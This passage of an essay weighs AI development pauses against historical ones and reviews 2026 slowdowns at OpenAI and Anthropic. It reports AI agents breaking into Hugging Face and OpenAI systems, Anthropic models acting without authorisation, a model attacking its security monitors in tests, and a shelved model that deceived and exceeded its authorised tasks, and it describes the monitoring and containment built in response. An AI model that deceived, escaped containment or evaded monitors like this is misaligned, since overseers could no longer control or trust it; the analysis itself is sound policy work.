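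AI runs lasting several days also undermine the forecast about long periods of autonomous work. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, its best model could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. METR then found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

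The failed forecast shows that both sides misjudged AI progress on tasks with checkable answers. Because both signed it, its failure doesn't favor either one. They now disagree again about when strong AGI will arrive. In the joint essay, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland barely agreed that it would probably not arrive before 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo's new forecasts are hard to reconcile with that view, while nothing in the economic data would lead Narayanan and Kapoor to abandon it.

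### Fast discovery, slow diffusion and a slowdown

A computer can check a mathematical proof within hours of its discovery, and no firm has to retrain its staff first. An accounting firm that adopts AI has to learn what mistakes it makes, who is liable for them and how to reassign work. Patel notes that a model that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics still can't edit his videos. Discovery can therefore become much faster in fields where results are quick to check while the economy changes slowly, and the 2026 data are consistent with both. It is still unclear whether AI research as a whole is more like mathematics or accounting in this respect, and that affects how likely a fast takeoff is.

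This combination makes a slowdown in development look better than one in deployment, provided that people can keep using the models they have. Firms and agencies are so far behind in using today's models that they would lose little at first by waiting longer for the next one. Anthropic expects major changes even if capabilities freeze at their 2026 level. In its first weeks in a security project, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and defenders now struggle to patch flaws as fast as AI finds them. A delay to the next model would let them catch up. In the earlier worked example, this lowers the monthly cost *c*, which strengthens the case for a delay even for someone who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely. A delay would do more harm in science, where new models have been producing results almost immediately.

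A broad slowdown in deployment would affect the part of the process that is already slow. It would prevent some harm from AI use, and rules for dangerous applications may be worth having for that reason alone. But it would miss the fastest adopters, the AI laboratories, unless it covered their use of their own models. It would also restrict hospitals and banks more than the individuals who already use chatbots without permission.

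METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. If that is right, a slowdown that halved its pace would only return it to the speed of 2024 and 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor already thought regulation was too slow.

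## What earlier pauses and earlier technologies show

A slowdown would achieve little if nobody used the time. Measuring AI's speed can't settle whether anybody would, and earlier pauses are better evidence. The nuclear powers stopped testing weapons in 1958, biologists stopped certain genetic experiments in 1974, and the US government stopped funding some virus research in 2014. In 2023 thousands of people asked AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months, and no major company did.

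| | Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Virus research, 2014–17 | Large AI models, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fear of radioactive fallout, then a Soviet halt | New methods for joining DNA from different species | Safety lapses at US government laboratories | Release of GPT-4 |
| What stopped | All tests by three countries | Two types of experiment | New federal funding for work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Nothing |
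| Whom it covered | The US, Britain and the Soviet Union, by parallel promises | Scientists worldwide, voluntarily | Researchers with US government money | Nobody in practice |
| Work done meanwhile | Diplomats argued about inspections | Scientists ranked experiments by risk and designed ways to contain them | Advisers and a contractor assessed risks and drafted review rules | Companies kept training; governments began their own work on AI safety |
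| Exit condition | No fixed test; a permanent ban if the talks succeeded | Hazards better understood, or adequate ways to prevent their spread | Adoption of a new federal policy | At least six months, with shared safety protocols in place |
| Result | Testing resumed in 1961; partial treaty in 1963 | Most work resumed under safeguards after seven months | A review system after 38 months, rarely used | No pause |

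### Biologists with a list of tasks

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student in the Stanford laboratory of the biochemist Paul Berg, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague warned Berg that the altered bacteria might spread cancer genes, and the laboratory dropped the plan. This was the first experiment in recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms, that biologists gave up because of its risks. By 1973 other researchers were moving genes between species, and some of their colleagues asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards.

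In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards, develop ways to contain them and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

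Many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. In their summary of the conference, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported that the participants still found the hazards extremely difficult to evaluate. The participants agreed to resume most of the work anyway, because they thought they could contain it. They sorted experiments into four levels of risk, each with its own precautions, and planned to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. They continued to defer the most dangerous experiments, such as those with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

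The 1974 letter allowed work to resume once scientists either understood the hazards better or could stop them spreading, and they came closer to meeting the second condition. A pause in AI might end the same way, if researchers couldn't prove that a model was aligned but could show that they had contained it. The comparison makes containing AI look easier than it is, though, because a model might look for a way around its restrictions, which a weakened bacterium can't do.

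NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976. Within a few years, experience showed that the biologists had delayed useful work because of a minimal risk. The delay was short, and it may have helped the field. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the local rules that followed around Boston made it easier for a commercial biotechnology industry to operate there.

Commercial interests already complicated the effort to keep this research safe. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter. Berg worried that publicity about the patent might derail the discussion of safety. In early 1977, during a race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California,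 San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH hadn't yet certified. They kept working with the results for weeks after finding out, and later destroyed them. The moratorium held when there was almost no industry, but scientists broke the rules that replaced it soon after an industry appeared.

The organisers also kept the agenda narrow. At the opening session, they ruled out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses. They had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to talk about who would control the technology, but decided against it. The narrow agenda surely helped them finish in four days, but it also meant they did safety research and very little institutional repair. In the earlier worked example, that would raise *a* and leave *b* near zero.

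### Three years of arguing about inspections

In 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the South Pacific, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The test was one of 231 that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union conducted in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Public anxiety about fallout grew, and at the end of March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it would unilaterally stop testing.

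The three governments then asked scientists whether anyone could verify a ban. The scientists met in Geneva that summer and concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did too. All three countries hurried through a last round of tests before negotiations opened on 31 October.

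The negotiators' task was to write a permanent ban on all tests. But the scientists in Geneva had been vague about who would staff the posts and how anyone would decide to send inspectors to a suspicious site, and the talks stuck on those points for years. The Soviets wanted a veto over inspections. The Americans wanted inspectors to check for explosions, but also because Eisenhower hoped to open Soviet society to outside observers. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country's position was.

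Bad evidence made the test-ban talks harder. In January 1959 American officials announced new data suggesting that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had believed. The Soviet delegation was right to object, because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. The work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. An AI slowdown that relied on secret evidence, like the passages Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, would have the same weakness.

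By the spring of 1960 the two sides had come much closer to agreement, but then the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane. The moratorium covered only the three countries that had promised to stop testing, and France, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, had tested its first bomb that February. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later.

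The United States and the Soviet Union together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. That is about 100 a year, compared with fewer than 40 atmospheric tests a year before the moratorium, including Britain's. This looks much like the catch-up that Bostrom warns about. But the crisis over Berlin also gave both governments reasons to test, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the moratorium.

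The governments signed a treaty in 1963, almost two years after the pause collapsed, but they never agreed on inspections. Kennedy would have considered five or six a year, while Khrushchev offered at most three and later withdrew that offer. They settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and left underground tests legal. The United States had proposed something similar in 1959. The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that negotiated it, which benefited public health, but it made underground tests routine and let the arms race continue. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years.

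### A one-year review that took three years

Virologists have paused research twice. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, recounts that in January 2012, 39 flu researchers responded to the outcry by announcing a 60-day pause in such work, which ended up lasting a year.

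The government's own pause came later and had a different trigger, a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014. The laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found smallpox vials that should have been removed decades earlier, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these lapses involved an artificially enhanced virus, but they made people doubt that even the best laboratories could handle one safely. That October the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals.

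On paper, this pause was very well designed. It had a defined scope and an exception for urgent work, and an expert board was to compare the risks with the benefits. The board had six months to make recommendations, and officials had three more to turn them into policy. The board took 19 months. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department adopted its own rules that December. NIH lifted the pause the same day (NIH, 2017).

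People used the time to hold two symposia and commission a long risk assessment, and the board replaced a list of named viruses with a better definition of dangerous research, based on what a virus could do. But in seven years the health department reviewed only four projects under the new rules, which surprised people who had helped write the policy. In a survey, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create pathogens covered by the new definition. Epstein observes that either they misunderstood the definition or most of this research was escaping review.

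The pause also didn't stop everything it seemed to cover. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported that, according to NIH's director, the agency kept assessing and funding some of these experiments throughout. The policy didn't apply to private research. NIH also decided that it didn't apply to a grant for work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. In 2021 a senator and a senior NIH official were still arguing angrily about that decision, largely because they meant different things by "gain-of-function".

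The White House replaced the rules in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and the government issued another policy in 2026. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some scientists who want tighter regulation found the new wording too vague. Officials and scientists had meant to decide within a year which experiments to restrict, but twelve years after the pause began they are still arguing about it.

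### The pause nobody took

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company that year.

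The letter included a rough plan as well as a demand to stop. Laboratories and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would enforce. Any system that followed the protocols was supposed to be safe beyond reasonable doubt. If the companies wouldn't stop quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The signatories cited gain-of-function research as a technology that society had managed to pause. It had been paused, but it isn't a very reassuring precedent.

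Because nobody paused, the episode can't show how well anyone would have used the time, but it does show some of what institutions did without a pause. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and in November Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test models. The letter may have helped prompt these steps, but GPT-4 and ChatGPT had alarmed politicians too. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

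Amodei's argument that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much is a reason to doubt that six months would have produced the protocols. Proving a system safe beyond reasonable doubt was also a far harder condition for ending a pause than any the biologists set themselves in 1974, and the letter included no plan for what should happen if the six months ended before that condition was met.

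### What made a pause useful

An agreed task and an agreed condition for ending the pause seem to help, but not reliably. The recombinant DNA moratorium had both and achieved its purpose almost on schedule. The virus funding pause also had both, but ended more than two years late. It was to end once the government adopted a policy, which officials could do without making any experiment safer. The nuclear powers agreed on a task but never on when it would be complete.

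A pause can also lead to a plan even if it starts without one. The virologists who stopped in 2012 wanted time to find "the best solutions for opportunities and challenges", which was not a specific plan. But NIH used that year to draft rules for funding H5N1 research, and every later US policy on such research has followed the same structure. The nuclear moratorium also contributed to a plan, if both sides learned from years of failed talks that they could agree on a ban only where they didn't need inspectors. In both cases, someone with the power to act on the plan helped write it. NIH could refuse to fund an experiment, and Kennedy and Khrushchev could cancel a test.

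The 2023 letter lacked that kind of power. NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, so a biologist who ignored its guidelines risked losing a grant. No public agency can put similar pressure on the companies that train the largest AI models, because those companies raise their own money. A government that wanted to bind them would need a law, and American legislators proposed laws on recombinant DNA in the 1970s but passed none.

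These are only a handful of cases, and people remember them because they were dramatic or because they worked, while historians pay less attention to pauses that fizzled out. Researchers may also find it easier to agree on a task when the problem is easy. If so, the clear task at Asilomar was partly a sign that the biologists were going to succeed anyway. Commercial stakes were much smaller in 1974 than they are in AI, and checking was easier in some of the cases, since other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away. Most of these differences suggest that a pause in AI would be harder to hold than the ones that worked. The AI companies' own slowdowns in 2026 provide more directly relevant evidence of how a pause gets used, but that evidence covers only a few months.

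### Decades in which nobody slowed anything down

If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, institutions will have plenty of time to adapt even without a pause. Their main precedent is the electrification of American factories, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. Electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories in 1900, and their share reached about half only around 1920. The large gains in productivity came in the following decade.

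The delay came mostly from the need to rebuild and reorganise factories, and had little to do with the motors themselves. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to each machine, so owners packed their machines close to the shafts in buildings of several storeys. At first they only replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, which saved some fuel. The main advantage came from giving each machine its own motor, because an owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on one floor. That required a new building, and few owners would tear down a sound factory to get one. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they also had to experiment to find new ways of organising the work, one industry at a time.

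This supports the claim that the economy will absorb AI slowly. It is weaker evidence on whether anyone will use that time to prepare for harm. With electricity, insurers did. They had to pay for fires caused by faulty wiring, so in 1894 they backed a laboratory to test electrical equipment, and by 1897 they had helped write a national wiring code. The code was in place years before most factories had electric power.

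The history of car safety was very different. Ford introduced the Model T in 1908, and by 1930 more than 30,000 Americans were dying on the roads every year. States licensed drivers, put up signs and enforced speed limits, but for decades almost nobody regulated car design. Carmakers and many safety officials blamed the deaths on bad driving. Engineers had known since the 1940s that a car's interior could decide whether people survived a crash, and Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959. Congress passed the first federal law on vehicle safety standards in 1966, when annual deaths had reached about 50,000. Carmakers had to fit seat belts from 1968, but no state made adults wear them until New York did in 1984.

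Safety did improve before 1966. Deaths per mile driven fell by about three quarters between the early 1920s and the mid-1960s, as roads, drivers and medicine got better. They fell by about three quarters again over the next half century, and at least some of that later progress could probably have come sooner.

More than half a century passed between the Model T and the 1966 federal car safety law, so a lack of time can't explain the delay. Congress passed the law only ten months after the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, his attack on the industry, in November 1965. Regulators can act even faster when they already have the authority. The US Securities and Exchange Commission approved new automatic halts on trading in individual shares within about five weeks of the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

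The value of a year's delay in AI would therefore depend heavily on when it came. In 1930, an extra year before the next generation of cars would have achieved nothing for safety, because nobody with authority was working on the problem, but in 1966 it could have saved thousands of lives. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants a slowdown in order to repair institutions, since the slowdown wouldn't by itself make institutions start work on the problem. It is also a difficulty for the normal technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on institutions to adapt as AI spreads, but with cars the adaptation lagged far behind the harm, even though cars spread over decades.

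### When the first accident can't be undone

Most safety law follows accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor list several industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety, including garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation. They argue that the competition ended when regulation forced companies to bear the costs of that neglect. The process was often brutal. New York, for example, rewrote its factory laws after the Triangle Shirtwaist fire killed 146 garment workers in 1911.

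People on the existential-risk side don't dispute that societies learn this way from accidents they survive. But Bostrom argued as early as 2002 that trial and error is useless against a risk that would end humanity, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI researchers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to take over, but that their methods have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so.

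A 1954 hydrogen bomb test shows how a first attempt can go wrong. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 8 megatons and got 15. The explosion contaminated around 5,000 square miles at levels dangerous to human life. People elsewhere survived and could learn from the mistake because fallout thins out with distance and decays with time. Neither distance nor time would limit the harm in this way if an AI copied itself onto other computers and resisted removal.

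Narayanan and Kapoor consider this possibility. They generally trust market forces and regulation to deal with accidents, but they name two possible exceptions: an AI agent that escapes and copies itself, and a company so large that its collapse might bring down civilisation. They would deal with the large company by spreading AI more widely. They treat the escaped agent as a case of misalignment, and so as a speculative risk. To guard against it, they propose borrowing engineering defences from other dangerous industries, such as making systems default to a safe state when they fail and giving each program access only to what it needs. Engineers usually perfect such defences by watching them fail on a small scale, so this approach works best if AI's small failures come before the large ones and resemble them.

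Some of the earlier pauses began before anything terrible had happened. The biologists stopped in 1974 although nobody had fallen ill, and the US government stopped funding virus experiments after lapses that caused no outbreak. People can evidently act on a warning, at least when they don't have to give up much to do so. It is harder to know which warnings matter. When the US government asked reviewers to judge an experiment by what it could "reasonably" be expected to create, some virologists objected that nobody can know the properties of a virus before making it. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to do an experiment to find out whether it should be done.

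The same reply applies to training an AI that might be able to escape control, and it is the best argument for slowing down before an accident happens. But developers can't use it to decide when to continue. The biologists could learn fairly quickly that they had worried too much, because they could test weakened bacteria under containment and trust the results. A deceptive AI, however, might behave well in every test its developers could safely run.

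## What the slowdowns of 2026 were used for

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow down and "make wise use of the time we gain". OpenAI had just finished a partial slowdown, and Anthropic has since begun one. Both slowdowns covered much less than the pauses of 1958 and 1974, but they involved the companies and technology now in dispute.

| | OpenAI, July to August | OpenAI, September to November | Anthropic, from November |
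|---|---|---|---|
| What slowed | Some training of models meant for release, and the largest planned training run | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Start of training for the next frontier model, and use of new models to build their successors |
| How long | Two weeks for most of it; until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI dropped the model and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November | At least six weeks for training; 14 days for each new model |
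| Stated purpose | Secure the research systems and monitor more of the work | Keep back a model that failed alignment tests | Improve security and alignment |
| What ends it | New security requirements in place | A later model good enough to release | Anthropic's satisfaction with its own progress |
| Whether rivals waited | Anthropic paused some training too, after incidents of its own | Meta and Anthropic released new flagship models | Too early to tell |

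### OpenAI's summer pause

On 20 July OpenAI linked a break-in at Hugging Face to its own AI agents, which had also compromised some of OpenAI's research systems. The company shut down the service that runs code for models in training, then restored it with tight restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also did no reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers reward good results.) Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

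Some of this was ordinary incident response, since any company would take a compromised system offline. But on 7 August, early tests gave OpenAI another reason to slow down. They suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems on its own. OpenAI's safety policy had committed it to pausing development at that level of capability. Anthropic once had a similar commitment but weakened it in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

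OpenAI's engineers isolated untrusted code more strictly, cut links between risky work and the internet, and reduced the standing access that programs had to other systems. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended that last measure as a defence against escaped agents. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every training run and test in which a model above a certain capability uses tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses.

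A lack of time hadn't held most of this back. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it already had monitors but hadn't run them on the tests that went wrong. Its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. One internal team had noticed some of the agents' behaviour in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in July didn't grasp its significance. A two-week pause in June might therefore have achieved very little. As with car safety, the people in charge needed a reason to start the work, and here an accident gave them one.

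In mid-August Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment at OpenAI, said "We are very far from everything running back to normal", Forkast reported. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, 39 days after it had connected its agents to the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the new safety and security requirements were in place before the restart, although some smaller experiments stayed on hold. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) covered the model's release on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning about its abilities.

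In a simulation based on the July incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of OpenAI's tests, while the released model, Astra, never did. When OpenAI ran both models on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The company warned that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results mean. It credited the improvement to several long-running research projects, some of which change the earliest stage of training, so a two-week pause can't explain most of it. The pause better explains the new security controls, which OpenAI built during those weeks.

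Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably see this as the normal process of learning from an accident that everyone survived. Someone on the existential-risk side could answer that the company learned to contain a kind of misbehaviour it had already seen, and was lucky that this misbehaviour first appeared in a model too weak to do more harm.

### Where the computing power went

After 7 August, Astra could run only in research systems with higher security, and many of those weren't ready. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

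These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI had slowed its work on one model but kept training at almost the same scale overall. The July shutdown, by contrast, removed a service that many projects shared, and computing power for reinforcement learning dropped sharply until teams adapted.

A rule that restricts one model may therefore shift research to other models without reducing it. The rule can still be worthwhile if the other models are less dangerous, or if the company gives the chips to safety researchers. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the secure systems first, but its figures don't separate safety experiments from other research on the other models. The figures also cover only one week and one type of training. Still, they are a reason for caution about any waiting period that applies only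 to the newest model, because the company can use its chips for something else in the meantime.

### A model OpenAI didn't release

At the end of September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, a safety chief at the company, told reporters that the model had fallen short in alignment tests. According to a Reuters summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

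OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but wasn't slowing down in general. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for an upgrade.

The decision is nevertheless good evidence that OpenAI was willing to delay a launch when a system failed its safety tests, even at some commercial cost. Bostrom wrote that such tests are useful only if the people in charge will do this. The failure itself is less encouraging, because on 1 September OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, and within four weeks it rejected that model's planned successor for poor alignment. Progress on one model evidently doesn't guarantee progress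 on the next, which supports Carlsmith's preference for renewing restraint at every level of capability.

Like any limit on release, this one still let OpenAI use the model internally. Meanwhile, competitors kept releasing theirs. Meta introduced its most capable models on 12 October, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. We can't tell from these dates whether either company had slowed its training, since a model may be finished long before its release.

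### Anthropic slows down without an accident

Anthropic's first slowdown resembled OpenAI's. Its models had also taken unauthorised actions outside the company, and it paused work in some training environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, while product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria. One reaction quoted in Fortune (2026) called for acting "proactively" next time.

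In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from that month to January. Its stated aims were better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, according to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. More than 100 technical employees moved to safety projects from the teams that advance the company's models. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*.

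Moving the staff is probably the best sign that Anthropic is using the time. OpenAI's chips were doing other training work within a week, whereas a researcher who spends December on alignment can't also spend it making models more capable. The exit condition is weaker because it depends on Anthropic being satisfied, which no one outside the company can check. If pretraining starts in January, the public won't know whether the safety work succeeded or the company decided it had waited long enough.

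Anthropic's other measure is a 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones. Gangwar (2026) reported it on 1 December in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, so there is hardly any record yet of what staff do during the wait. Two weeks may be enough to run tests and read the results, but it probably isn't enough to fix a serious problem, judging by the more than five weeks OpenAI needed before it restarted its largest run. The rule will help most if a bad result extends the wait, as a failed test did for GPT-6.1 Astra.

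Anthropic wants other companies to slow down too. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that Sam Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Amodei believes that good practices spread by example, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become interested in the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but objects that a company has to stay near the front to set the example, and that staying there also encourages the others to race towards superintelligence.

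None of the company slowdowns lasted long enough to test how firmly a company would hold back while a competitor took the lead. A company can give up two weeks, or even six, and still expect to catch up, but giving up a year would be much harder. The slowdowns were all voluntary, so the company that started one could also end it. Most of what the public knows about them comes from the companies, which were asking governments at the time to trust them with a say in the rules. Outsiders can't see the original schedules, so they can't tell how much of a delay would have happened anyway, for instance because chips arrived late or the software wasn't ready.

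### Outsiders inside the laboratories

Independent evaluators could fill some of these gaps. METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI models' behaviour in the July incident and published their own report in August. In October and November, both AI companies went further by giving outsiders an ongoing role inside the companies.

In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI systems. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential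 information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, whereas American bank examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change what it does. But METR can tell the public a good deal about Anthropic, while bank examiners usually keep their findings confidential.

The limits on publication matter more when slowdowns are short. If an evaluator's report comes out a month late, a 14-day wait is over before anyone outside can learn how the company used it. Redactions can also remove the most useful facts. To find out whether a company is using a slowdown for safety work, an evaluator would want to know how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic withdrew that check from METR's autumn assessment. The agreements are still a real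 change, because an evaluator who is already inside when a slowdown starts can compare the planned schedule with what happens.

The government was further behind. Officials can't vet a model before release unless they know about it, and the White House learned of the delay to Astra in August because OpenAI voluntarily told it. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated steps like embedded evaluators for the whole industry. He also credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But advocating steps like embedded evaluators is weaker than requiring them, and voluntary vetting will miss the companies that most need it.

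Members of Congress were working on a bill for an "AI Kill Switch" by 10 August, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Any of this activity is hard to credit to the slowdowns. The bill was a response to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and OpenAI had restarted its largest run well before any evaluators moved in. The companies used the slowdowns mainly to secure and align their own systems. In the terms of the earlier worked example, these cases therefore provide some evidence about *a*, the progress of safety work, but little about *b*, the progress of institutions.

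### Weaknesses in cryptography

Another kind of delay began in the same months, and the people using it are mostly outside the AI companies. Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that today's computers can't solve in a useful time. A large quantum computer could solve several of them, so in 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published replacement methods, including ML-KEM for exchanging secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Organisations had begun to switch to the new methods when AI started to find weaknesses in both these and the old ones.

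The easiest weakness to deal with was in HAWK, a candidate for an additional digital signature standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, from Anthropic, describes how one researcher and the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

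On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice methods, reporting results that an unreleased Claude model had found. Three support the security of some of these methods, and one describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, judged that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep switching. On 3 December NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

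A third set of findings concerned cryptography already in use, so the companies reported the weaknesses to the US government instead of publishing them. Officials then urged organisations to replace the affected systems faster, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *The Record*, a cybersecurity news site. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks.

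The companies are delaying the spread of particular knowledge while other people make it less dangerous. Security researchers have long done the same with software flaws, which they report privately to the maker and publish after a deadline, often 90 days. OpenAI was doing this with two previously unknown flaws that Astra found during its tests. Cryptography takes much longer to replace than faulty software, because an organisation has to find every place where it uses the old method, install the new one, check that everything still works and switch the old one off.

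The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for whether there is enough time. Suppose data must stay secret for *x* years, the switch takes *y* years, and somebody will be able to break the old method in *z* years. If

**x + y > z**

then some secrets will come out too soon. A hospital that needs five years to switch and must protect its records for 20 years is safe only if the old method lasts at least 25. Keeping the findings secret may increase *z*, and replacing systems faster reduces *y*. Neither helps with data that an attacker has already copied in encrypted form and can keep until the method breaks.

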